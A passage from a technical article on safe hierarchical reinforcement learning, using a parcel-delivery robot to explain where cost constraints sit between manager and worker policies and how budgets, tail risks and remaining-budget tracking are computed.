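# Placing safety constraints at the manager or worker level in hierarchical reinforcement learning

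## Managers, workers and the kinds of safety constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between two policies. The upper policy, called the manager, chooses what to attempt next, such as a place to reach or a skill to run. The lower policy, called the worker, chooses the individual movements. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid some kind of harm while it collects reward. Because a hierarchical agent has more than one policy, its designer has to choose which policy or policies should learn to avoid that harm.

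For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels along the corridors of an office building. Its manager chooses a waypoint on the floor plan, perhaps three metres ahead, every ten steps, and its worker sets the wheel speeds at every step. If a cleaner has just mopped part of a corridor, the robot can skid on the wet tile into a wall or a person.

### From one policy to two

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

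$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the robot, the state might be its position, speed and camera image. A primitive action, meaning an action that lasts a single step, is a pair of wheel speeds. The reward comes when the parcel arrives.

By then the robot has issued several hundred wheel commands, and a single reward at the end gives very little information about which of them helped. This is the usual reason for adding a manager, which is usually done in one of two ways.

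One design gives the manager a menu of skills. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines such a skill, called an option, by three components: a set of states in which it may start, an internal policy, and an ending rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Its example option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, an ending rule that stops the policy once the door is open, and a starting set containing only states with a door. The manager picks an option, the internal policy picks primitive actions until the ending rule stops it, and then the manager picks again. One option may last four steps and the next forty, so the manager faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a decision problem in which decisions may take different lengths of time.

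Sutton and colleagues objected that the SMDP theory of their day treated these long actions as indivisible units. Much of their paper is about working with the steps inside an option, for instance by interrupting it partway through when a better one is available. Their objection matters even more for safety than it did for efficiency, because treating "drive to the lift" as one indivisible decision leaves out the moment when the robot reaches the wet floor.

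In the other arrangement, the manager outputs a subgoal (a target state or region) instead of choosing from a menu, and a single worker learns to reach whatever target it receives. Dayan and Hinton set out two principles in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for reaching the subgoal, whether or not this helps with the larger task. Under information hiding, the level below does not learn what larger task its manager is working on, and the manager tracks the world only in as much detail as its own choices require. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the widely used method HIRO, also trained lower-level controllers on goals set by the level above.

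Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a current version of the scheme. The manager issues a subgoal $g$ every $k$ steps, and its own reward is the sum of the environment's rewards over those $k$ steps. At each step the worker's reward is

$$r_{\text{worker}} = -\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert,$$

the negative of the straight-line distance between the subgoal and the current state, where $\phi$ keeps only the parts of the state that a subgoal can specify, such as position. The parcel does not appear in this formula, and neither does the wet floor. A worker trained on it alone heads straight for the waypoint, which is why Gorbov and colleagues add safety terms to both levels.

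### The constrained problem

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It keeps the reward and adds a separate cost $c$ for each step, together with a limit $d$. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give for any number of costs, and which for a single cost reads

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

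the agent maximises expected return among those policies whose expected cumulative cost is at most $d$. Let the robot's cost be 1 for every step with a wheel on wet tile and 0 otherwise, and leave out the discount. A budget of $d = 1$ then allows one wet step per delivery on average. Keeping cost apart from reward spares the designer from having to decide in advance how many parcels a skid is worth.

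In a hierarchy, $J_c$ depends on both the manager's and the worker's policies. Gorbov and colleagues write it as a sum over every step of every subgoal interval, with one limit $d$ for manager and worker together. The formula does not specify how to divide $d$ between them.

### Three kinds of constraint

Two robots can both average one step in the wet patch per delivery and still behave very differently. One robot might stay dry on 95 deliveries out of 100 and drive the whole length of the patch, 20 steps, on the other five. The other might clip the edge of the patch for one step on every delivery.

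| | Robot that is usually dry | Robot that always clips the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Average wet steps per delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Deliveries with any wet step | 5% | 100% |
| Deliveries with ten or more wet steps | 5% | 0% |
| Average wet steps over the worst 5% of deliveries | 20 | 1 |

Both robots meet the budget exactly. They are equally safe if each step on wet tile adds a little wear to the motors, but far from equally safe if a long run on wet tile ends in a crash.

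A budget on the expected total suits wear. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger, where the total matters. Even there, the driver cares about the total for this trip, not the average over trips, which is a reason to look at the tail of the distribution of totals.

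Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, study two constraints on that tail. A chance constraint limits how often the cumulative cost $Z$ reaches some threshold, for example $P(Z \ge 10) \le 0.01$. The usually dry robot fails this and the clipping robot passes. A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost over the worst given fraction of episodes:

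$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(Z-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $\nu$, or zero if it does not. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the formula averages over the worst 5 per cent of deliveries and gives the last row of the table. The two measures respond to different things. If the five bad deliveries had 200 wet steps each instead of 20, the chance constraint would register no change, while the CVaR would be ten times as large.

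A tight enough budget can enforce a tail constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 wet steps therefore guarantees that at most 5 per cent of deliveries touch the wet floor. But a policy can meet the 5 per cent limit and still break the budget, as the usually dry robot does, exceeding it twentyfold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this sort of replacement a conservative approximation because it is safe but rules out some acceptable policies. Practitioners accept this because budgets are easier to learn from. When Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot and a drone, the direct probability constraint tended to stall learning, perhaps because its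 signal is so sparse, so they used a cumulative cost instead.

A state-wise constraint requires $c_t \le w$ at every step of every episode, rather than limiting a total. With $w = 0$, both robots fail. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. A limit on the number of glasses dropped per shift would not express that rule. An agent can keep its total under the limit and still break the rule at particular steps, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward.

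The three kinds of constraint behave differently when a task is split into legs, which affects the choice of level. A state-wise prohibition can be enforced on each leg separately, because if every leg of the delivery is dry, the whole delivery is dry. Under a budget, wet steps add up across legs, so ten legs with an expected 0.2 wet steps each have an expected total of 2, twice the limit, although no single leg looks bad. Tail limits are even harder to divide, because the worst 5 per cent of deliveries need not contain the worst 5 per cent of any particular leg. A first guess would therefore be to give prohibitions to the worker and budgets or tail limits to the manager.

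Wachi and colleagues show, however, that keeping the total cost under a limit in every episode is equivalent to a constraint on single steps, namely that no step may cost more than the remaining budget, provided the agent tracks that budget. So a worker could in principle enforce a budget for the whole episode, but it would need to know how much the earlier legs had used, and a waypoint does not contain that information.

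### The price on cost

Most methods enforce a budget with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$ on cost. The agent maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the robot has had more wet steps than the budget allows and falls when it has had fewer. A fixed penalty can work just as well if the designer happens to pick the right weight. Mestres and colleagues found one for a humanoid learning to squat, but they report that the right weight varies a great deal from task to task and that it is unclear how to select it beforehand. Adjustable multipliers have a different problem, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a cycle in which the multiplier lags behind the policy's behaviour,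 stays too low while violations mount, then overshoots and makes the agent too cautious. A single multiplier also suits state-wise rules badly, since it is the same in a dry corridor as at the edge of the wet patch. Those rules need a separate multiplier for every state, which in practice means training a neural network that maps each state to a multiplier, and such networks oscillate even more.

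### Where the constraint can sit

The robot has four places for a rule about the wet floor.

- The manager's objective. The manager pays for the wet steps that follow each waypoint and learns to choose waypoints that lead to few of them.
- A filter on the manager's choices. A separate check rejects or replaces a waypoint before the worker receives it, as a shield does (a mechanism that blocks, replaces or makes less likely a choice judged unsafe).
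- The worker's objective. The worker's reward for closing the distance comes with a charge for wet tile, and it learns to drive around.
- A filter on primitive actions. The worker proposes wheel speeds, and a check corrects them if they would take the robot onto the wet floor.

Designers combine these freely. Gorbov and colleagues put safety terms in both objectives. The manager's objective has a learned weight on the cost expected over the rest of the episode and a fixed weight on the safety of the subgoal itself. The worker's has a fixed weight on the predicted safety of the states it will pass through. At the opposite extreme, Achiam and colleagues cite a 2016 driving system by Shalev-Shwartz and others in which a neural network learned only "desires" for behaviour, and a trajectory planner beneath it, which involved no learning, selected the final behaviour and enforced safety.

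Filters on primitive actions have been studied the longest. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between filters that draw new actions from the policy until one passes and filters that compute the nearest safe action. Their survey calls a policy with such a filter a "hierarchical agent", although it has no manager in the sense used here. The strongest filters aim to keep the system in an invariant safe set, a set of safe states that it never leaves while the filter is active. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this idea to a hierarchy and proves that agents that start inside the safe set stay there as long as their actions satisfy the set's constraints.

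### Two questions

A constraint applied only to the manager can fail once the manager divides the task into subtasks. Even if the manager chooses only dry waypoints, the shortest way to one may cross the wet patch. Gorbov and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When they judged subgoals only by whether the subgoal itself was safe, the manager could learn to pick safe spots that the worker had no practical way of reaching, such as a point behind an obstacle. They also note that a mobile robot may accelerate too hard on the way to a good subgoal. The manager acts once in ten steps and has no control over the nine in between. It can still learn afterwards from the cost incurred during those steps, and Dayan and Hinton already held that managers need some measure of what their commands actually cost. But that cost reflects how the worker behaved at the time, and the worker is usually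 still learning.

The manager's requests can defeat some constraints held only by the workers. Under reward hiding, a worker earns the same reward for reaching a waypoint even when the waypoint is a mistake. If the manager places one in the middle of the wet patch, a worker penalized for wet tile has to weigh the penalty against its distance from the waypoint, and the penalty may not be large enough to keep it off the patch. If each leg has its own small allowance of wet steps, the manager can use up the budget for the whole delivery by ordering enough legs. A hard filter on the wheel speeds would hold in both cases, but with the waypoint in the middle of the patch, it would leave the robot standing at the edge of the wet floor with the parcel undelivered.

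## Counting costs when one decision lasts many steps

The budget $d$ covers every step of a delivery, but the manager decides only once every few steps. To learn which decisions are too costly, it needs a cost for each decision, and these costs must add up to the total cost of the steps. The correct formula is short, but several plausible, simpler methods give the wrong total.

### The cost of an option

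Suppose the manager picks option $o$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and the option runs for $k$ steps. Its cost is the discounted sum of the step costs,

$$C = c_t + \gamma c_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} c_{t+k-1}.$$

The next decision comes $k$ steps later, so its cost carries the weight $\gamma^k$. The expected cost from choosing $o$ until the end of the episode is therefore

$$Q_c(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C + \gamma^k\, Q_c(s',o')\,\big],$$

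where $s'$ is the state in which the option ends and $o'$ is the manager's next choice. A subgoal that the worker pursues for $k$ steps works the same way. Sutton and colleagues wrote these equations for reward, and they hold equally for cost. Their learning rule needs one change. For reward, it assumes that the manager will pick the best next option. A cost critic has to use the option the manager will actually pick, because assuming the cheapest one would make every plan look safer than it is.

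If the option's length varies, the formula averages $\gamma^k$ over the possible lengths. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an option that lasts 4 or 40 steps with equal probability gives later costs an average weight of 0.34. Using the option's average length of 22 steps instead would give a weight of 0.10.

A designer who records cost only when the manager acts can miss most of it. Suppose the manager picks a waypoint on the far side of the wet patch, and the robot drives for ten steps, six of them on wet tile, and stops on a dry spot. The cost at the manager's next decision is 0, so the manager records 0 for the trip instead of 6. A Lagrange multiplier makes this worse, because it falls towards zero when the recorded cost never exceeds the limit, and the manager learns to prefer routes across the patch because they are short. Gorbov and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the cost of every step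 between decisions, as do Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*.

Discounting is easier to get wrong. Suppose the manager chooses two four-step options in a row, with a cost of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first option's discounted cost is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439$. The second option's is the same sum multiplied by $0.9^4 = 0.656$, or 2.256. The total is 5.70, the same as for eight single steps. If the manager instead sums each option's cost without a discount and then discounts once per decision, it gets $4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 7.6$.

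Whether 7.6 is a bad number depends on what the limit means. If the limit is on the plain count of wet steps, which was eight, 7.6 is more accurate than 5.70. Gorbov and colleagues also discount once per decision. In their maze task, a simulated four-legged robot walks for up to 500 steps, and the manager acts every 20 steps with a discount of 0.99 per decision. They judge the trained agent on its undiscounted cost. For a cost spread evenly over 500 steps, their method counts about 89 per cent of the undiscounted total, while discounting by 0.99 at every step would count only about 20 per cent.

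With a fixed interval, discounting per decision amounts to a milder discount, here about 0.9995 per step. When options vary in length, it is an error that the manager can learn to exploit. Suppose a crossing that will cost 10 begins eight steps from now. If one long option fills the eight steps, the crossing counts as $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If eight one-step options fill them, it counts as $0.9^8 \times 10 = 4.3$. The crossing and its timing are the same in both cases, but the manager can lower the counted cost by making many short decisions beforehand.

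### Limits on totals, averages and single decisions

Adding a cost and a limit to the manager's SMDP makes it a constrained SMDP. If decision $i$ begins at time $t_i$ and brings reward $R_i$ and cost $C_i$, both discounted within the option as above, the manager's problem is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \gamma^{t_i} R_i\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \gamma^{t_i} C_i\Big] \le d.$$

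The sum on the right equals $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$, so $d$ is the same limit as in the original problem. *Constrained Optimality for First Passage Criteria in Semi-Markov Decision Processes* cites work by the mathematician Eugene Feinberg on this discounted version.

A robot that delivers parcels all year has no natural last step, and its owner may care more about the long-run rate of wear. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, limited the long-run average cost of a system that decides at every step:

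$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c_t\Big] \le a.$$

They had communication networks and computers in mind, which process so many jobs so quickly that discounting hardly matters. A year later, Beutler and Ross (1986) extended the theory to decisions of varying length in *Time-average optimal constrained semi-Markov decision processes*. In their model, costs can build up while an action runs and can also include a charge for switching.

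When decisions vary in length, "average cost" has two meanings. Feinberg's *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards* (1994) distinguishes the expected cost per unit of time from the expected total cost of the first $n$ decisions divided by their expected total duration. For example, suppose option A costs 2 over 10 steps and option B costs 1 over 2 steps, and the manager picks one by a fair coin toss at the start and repeats it forever. Its long-run cost per step will be 0.2 or 0.5, so the expected time average is 0.35. But the expected cost per decision is 1.5 and the expected duration is 6 steps, so the ratio is 0.25. The policy therefore meets a limit of 0.3 per step only if cost is measured by the ratio.

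If each robot in a fleet tosses the coin once, the owner would see wear of 0.35 per hour. If each robot tosses the coin again before every option, both measures give 0.25. This fits Feinberg's result for problems where every policy settles into a single recurring set of states. In these problems, some policy that randomises again at each decision is optimal by both measures, but the best policy that randomises only at the start may depend on the measure.

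The same two options show what goes wrong with a limit per decision.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 steps | 2 steps |
| Cost per decision | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per step | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of repeating it for 20 steps | 4 | 10 |
| Under a limit of 1.5 per decision | Fails | Passes |

A limit of 1.5 per decision rules out A but lets the manager order B any number of times, even though B wets the robot two and a half times as fast as A does.

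The robot can also get around a limit per step by standing still. If it runs B and then waits on dry tile for eight steps, its cost is 1 over 10 steps, or 0.1 per step, even though it took the same wet step. And if one run of either option finishes the delivery, B is safer because it has 1 wet step rather than 2. Limiting the rate makes sense for work that never ends, where standing still means fewer deliveries, but for a task with an end it is better to limit the total.

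### When the manager has to toss a coin

Without a constraint, a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice in each state, but under a budget the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel by a short cut, for a reward of 10 and 2 wet steps, or by a dry detour, for a reward of 6. The budget is 1 wet step per delivery on average. A manager that always makes the same choice has to take the detour and earns 6, while one that tosses a fair coin before each delivery stays within the budget and earns 8 on average.

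A manager with fixed choices cannot reach this answer under any Lagrange multiplier. With multiplier $\lambda$, the short cut is worth $10 - 2\lambda$ and the detour is worth 6. Below $\lambda = 2$ the manager takes the short cut and breaks the budget, and above 2 it takes the detour and leaves the whole budget unused. At exactly 2 the routes tie, and the manager has to choose between them by tossing the coin. During training, a manager that cannot randomise will switch routes each time the multiplier passes 2.

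The 1985 proof by Beutler and Ross follows the same logic. They show that the cost of the best policy never goes up as the multiplier rises, find the multiplier at which that cost crosses the limit, and mix two policies there if neither works alone. They prove that the manager in the SMDP needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. The proof assumes finitely many states and a condition on which states the system can reach.

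Extra constraints can require a little more randomness. For ordinary MDPs with $M$ constraints on discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that an optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy with one fixed action per state. For constraints on long-run averages, *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that $K$ constraints require randomising in at most $K$ states.

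The manager does not need the coin if the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit, or if there is a suitable choice in between, such as a waypoint that takes the robot across one corner of the patch for a single wet step. A manager with memory could also replace the coin by alternating between the short cut and the detour. *Randomized and past-dependent policies* shows that a round-robin policy of this kind is optimal with one constraint.

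None of this helps if the limit has to hold on every delivery. The coin-tossing robot has 2 wet steps on half its deliveries, so a rule of at most 1 wet step per delivery would forbid the shortcut.

### Cost already spent

At the start of a delivery, the expected future cost equals the expected total, so a manager can check the limit correctly by comparing $Q_c$ with $d$. At later decisions, this comparison fails because it applies the full limit again and ignores the cost already incurred. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 20 already incurred, an option with an expected future cost of 24 passes the test, even though the expected total is 44.

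The method of Gorbov and colleagues uses a test of this kind to adjust its multiplier, which rises when the expected discounted cost from the current decision to the end of the episode exceeds $d$, the limit for the whole episode. A state halfway through the maze therefore raises the multiplier by the same amount whether the robot has already incurred a cost of 20 or none. The average costs in their experiments still stayed within the limits, but this test alone could not have ensured that.

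The obvious fix is to add the cost already incurred, which gives $20 + 24 = 44$, so the test clearly fails. Pankayaraj and Varakantham do this, using a second critic to estimate the incurred cost. However, if the test uses the actual incurred cost at every decision, it is stricter than the CMDP constraint. Suppose half of all deliveries cost nothing and half cost 40. The average is 20, which is within the policy's budget of 25, but the test would fail the policy partway through any delivery that costs 40.

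This stems from a more general difficulty with constrained problems, which is that both the set of allowed policies and the best policy among them can depend on where the episode began. In an unconstrained MDP, by contrast, the best plan from the middle of a corridor does not depend on how the robot got there, which is why a critic can learn by working backwards from the end. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) notes that nobody has established an ordinary dynamic-programming optimality equation for the usual form of the constrained problem.

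In *SAUTE RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) make a related objection to policies that choose an action from the present state alone, because intuitively the action should depend on the safety constraint and in such policies it doesn't. This matters less when the budget limits the expected total, because such a policy can still be optimal with a given start and some randomising. It is a real defect when the budget must hold on every delivery. A robot at the edge of the wet patch should perhaps cross if it has used none of its budget and go round if it has used 25, but its position and speed are the same in both cases.

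### Putting the budget into the state

The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. Strict limits of this kind have long been a concern in work on SMDPs. *Hard Constrained Semi-Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a sensor network that stops working once its energy runs out.

Sootla and colleagues track a number $z$ that starts at $z_0 = d$ and changes at every step by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

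The subtraction removes the latest step's cost from the remaining budget. The division by $\gamma$ rescales the remainder for the next step, since later costs are discounted. Without a discount, $z$ is the budget minus the cost so far. The agent receives its ordinary reward while $z$ is at least zero and a large penalty instead once $z$ is negative. Step costs are never negative, so $z$ stays negative once it falls below zero.

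If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected penalty would meet the budget with probability one. An infinite penalty is no use for training, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. They prove that the enlarged problem then has an ordinary Bellman equation (the kind of recursion $Q_c$ satisfies above) and an optimal policy that depends only on $s$ and $z$. As the penalty grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite case, but an agent trained with a finite penalty only approximates the probability-one guarantee.

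A manager can use the same rule. Applying it $k$ times gives the change over a whole option,

$$z' = \frac{z - C}{\gamma^k},$$

and the manager already has both $C$ and $k$. The two four-step options provide a check. Starting from a budget of 5.695, the first option leaves $(5.695 - 3.439)/0.656 = 3.439$, exactly the cost of the second. In the earlier example, without a discount, the manager would have $z = 5$ after spending 20. An option with a future cost of 24 would then lead to a heavy penalty, and the manager would learn to avoid it.

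With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 10, a robot that gets wet at every step has $z = (10 - 1)/0.9 = 10$ after each one, so it can drive on wet tile forever without using up its budget. A discounted budget barely constrains the later part of a long episode, so for deliveries that end, tracking the plain total is safer.

Accumulated cost never decreases, so a manager that reads $z$ only at its decision points will detect any overrun, but it may do so too late. If $z = 5$ when the option begins and the worker incurs a cost of 8, the overrun happens between decisions. The designer can let the manager interrupt the option when $z$ runs low, or give $z$ to the worker as an input. The second choice makes the worker's task harder, because it has to learn a good way to reach each waypoint for every remaining budget.

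Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, are pessimistic about a similar scheme in which the manager sets a cost limit each time it calls the worker. The manager would have to keep the sum of those limits within the budget, and the worker would have to perform well under any limit it received. Lu and colleagues argue that existing results in constrained reinforcement learning do not make either possible.

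Tracking the budget can also let a designer train one policy for a range of budgets by varying the starting budget, $z_0$, during training, as Sootla and colleagues point out. *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* also uses $z_0$ to change the budget on a schedule while the agent learns.

The drawback of the method of Sootla and colleagues is its strictness. Lu and colleagues object that it prevents only worst-case violations, with no way to limit the expected cost or the CVaR, and that it does not allow several constraints. The first objection is right, and it matters for a robot that could skid at any time, because no policy satisfies the constraint with probability one if every route carries some small chance of exceeding the budget. The second seems easier to overcome, since the state could hold a separate remaining budget for each kind of cost. Chow and colleagues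 had earlier added a different variable to the state to handle CVaR, but Sootla and colleagues note that this approach suits only the CVaR constraint and still needs a Lagrange multiplier.

### Costs from a worker that is still learning

All of these formulas assume that an option's behavior doesn't change. Sutton and colleagues proved that the manager faces an SMDP if its set of options is fixed, but a worker in training keeps changing what each option does. The manager typically learns from a store of past decisions, each recorded with its starting state, subgoal, cost and final state. When the worker changes, the old records still reflect its earlier behavior.

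The recorded costs can be too high or too low. Suppose an early worker drove straight through the wet patch to reach a certain waypoint, at a cost of 6. The worker has since learned to go round, but the manager still avoids the waypoint, which wastes time but harms nobody. Now suppose the early worker was too slow to reach the patch in ten steps, so the stored cost is 0. The trained worker is faster and gets four steps into the water in the same interval, but the manager keeps sending it there because the recorded cost is still 0.

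Pankayaraj and Varakantham describe the general problem that the manager's environment changes as the worker changes, and mention two methods that reduce it by relabelling old subgoals. HIRO replaces the old subgoal with one that would probably lead the current worker to take the recorded actions. If such a subgoal exists, the worker would still follow roughly the same route, so the recorded cost would still roughly apply. Hierarchical Actor-Critic, by Levy and colleagues, replaces the subgoal with the state that the worker actually reached. This corrects the destination, but the cost may still be wrong because the current worker could get there by a wetter or drier route.

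Another option is to replace the total cost recorded for a subtask with the worker's own estimate of it, which Pankayaraj and Varakantham suggest as a way to reduce noise. This could also help with outdated records. A stored single step, such as the robot turning left at the edge of the patch and getting wet, remains accurate whichever worker took it, so a critic trained on single steps can keep its estimates in line with the current worker. The estimate has to use the same discount as the manager's cost, or the errors in the 7.6 example will recur.

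Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by training the worker first and then freezing it. The worker learns how far apart nearby points are and how much cost it incurs between them. A search algorithm then replaces the manager. It adds up these costs along each candidate path and discards paths that exceed the limit. The estimates never go out of date, and the search can handle a new limit without retraining. But the worker learned its routes without regard to cost. If it drives through the wet patch to reach some waypoint, it will keep doing so, and the search can avoid the patch only by choosing different waypoints.

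## Holding the constraint at the manager alone

If only the manager enforces the budget, it has to predict how much of the budget each subtask will use when this particular worker carries it out, and reject choices that would push the total over the limit. Two methods work this way. HiLiTE (Hierarchically Limited consTraint Enforcement), by Pankayaraj and Varakantham, trains a manager and a worker together. CoSHRL (Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning), by Lu and colleagues, including Varakantham, uses a search algorithm to pick waypoints for a frozen worker.

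### Splitting a budget

Pankayaraj and Varakantham give three reasons against the alternative of having the manager give the worker a cost limit with each subgoal. Cost is continuous, so the manager would have infinitely many pairs of subgoal and limit to choose from. A worker that is rewarded for getting closer to the subgoal may give up on reaching it to stay within its limit. It is also hard to split one budget into several without making the parts too strict or too loose.

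The infinite number of pairs looks manageable, because subgoals are often continuous already and the worker's network can take a limit as one more input, although the worker then has to practise under many different limits. Splitting the budget is harder. Suppose a delivery has five legs, and even the most careful driving takes 0, 0, 1, 1 and 7 wet steps on them. The total is 9, so the delivery fits a budget of 10. An equal split gives each leg a limit of 2, and the robot cannot complete the last leg within it. If the designer raises every limit to 7 to allow the last leg, the five limits together allow 35 wet steps. A split that works has only 1 wet step to spare across all five legs, so the manager cannot find it without already knowing roughly how many each leg needs. But a manager that knows this can add up the wet steps itself and leave the worker without a limit.

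A method can also impose a fixed limit on each leg less visibly. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a graph of waypoints from places the agent has visited, predict the cost of travelling between each pair, and delete every connection predicted to cost more than a cut-off. A cut-off of 2 would delete the leg that costs 7, but it would allow a route of ten connections that cost 1.9 each, for a total of 19.

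*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) replaces the cut-off with a single risk budget for the whole mission. The planner divides this budget among several robots instead of several legs, but the arithmetic is the same. When each robot's share was fixed at an equal part of the total, the planner solved none of the test problems at any budget. When it started from equal shares but could move risk between robots, it solved most of them, and the choice of starting split made a negligible difference.

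One of their two rules moves spare risk to the legs that need it. In the five-leg example, equal shares leave the last leg 5 short and the others with 2, 2, 1 and 1 to spare. The planner takes 5 of these 6 and gives them to the last leg, which then has the 7 it needs. The other rule sets a penalty per unit of risk, raises it when the robots' routes together exceed the budget, and lowers it when they do not, much as a Lagrange multiplier is adjusted. The penalty rule worked better when the budget was as tight as possible. At that budget, the success rate of the rule that moves spare risk fell to 74 per cent in a simple two-dimensional task and 76 per cent in simulated indoor scenes.

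These shares exist only in the planner's calculations. The policy that drives the robots takes a waypoint as input, not a risk limit. The planner also works out every route before any robot moves, so it can take back a share that turns out to be unnecessary. A manager that sets limits leg by leg cannot do this, because by the fifth leg the worker may already have used the first four allowances.

### Estimating the cost already spent

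At each decision, HiLiTE's manager needs an estimate for the whole delivery, made up of the cost so far and the cost to come. An ordinary cost critic $V_c$ covers the second part. For the first, HiLiTE uses a backward value function, a device from Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*. It gives the expected cost that the agent has collected by the time it reaches a state:

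$$\overleftarrow{V}_c(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s_t) + \overleftarrow{V}_c(s_{t-1})\,\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the states from which the agent may have come. The agent can learn it from the same recorded steps as the ordinary critic, by working from the start of an episode towards the end. For an agent with a single policy, Satija and colleagues then require, in every state,

$$\overleftarrow{V}_c(s) + V_c(s) - c(s) \le d.$$

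They subtract $c(s)$ because both estimates include the cost of the present state.

In HiLiTE, the unit is a whole subtask, whose cost is the sum of its step costs. The condition becomes

$$\overleftarrow{V}^{\,\text{manager}}_c(s) + V^{\text{manager}}_c(s) - V^{\text{worker}}_c(s) \le d,$$

where $V^{\text{worker}}_c$ is the worker's own estimate of what the current subtask will cost. Suppose the budget is 30, the backward estimate is 12, the forward estimate is 15, and both include the 4 that the current leg should cost. The estimate for the whole delivery is $12 + 15 - 4 = 23$, so the manager may go ahead. Pankayaraj and Varakantham write this condition as an average over the states in which the manager decides. Enforcing it in each of those states is stricter and also guarantees the average.

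The backward value averages over everything that could have happened before, so it can differ from the cost actually incurred. Suppose again that half of all deliveries incur no cost and half incur a cost of 40, and that the budget is 25. In a lift lobby that every delivery passes through afterwards, the backward estimate is 20, so the policy rightly passes. At the far end of the wet corridor, which only the deliveries with a cost of 40 reach, the estimate is 40 and the policy fails, although its average cost is within the budget. Satija and colleagues accept that their condition is in general stricter than the original constraint and that the final policy may earn less than the best one allowed.

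The backward value also gives the same estimate of 20 in the lobby whether the robot has already used 40 of its budget or none, so it cannot enforce a limit on each delivery. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead puts the remaining budget into the state, as Sootla and colleagues do. It computes in advance whether each remaining budget is enough to finish safely from each state, and removes the actions for which the budget is too small.

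The guarantees behind the backward method depend on strong assumptions. Satija and colleagues assume that under any policy the agent can get from every state to every other, and that its visits settle into stable long-run frequencies. They prove that a policy that meets the budget will still meet it after an update, provided the update is small enough. In any state, the share of probability that moves from some actions to others must be at most

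$$\frac{d - V_c(s_0)}{2\, c_{\max}\, T^2},$$

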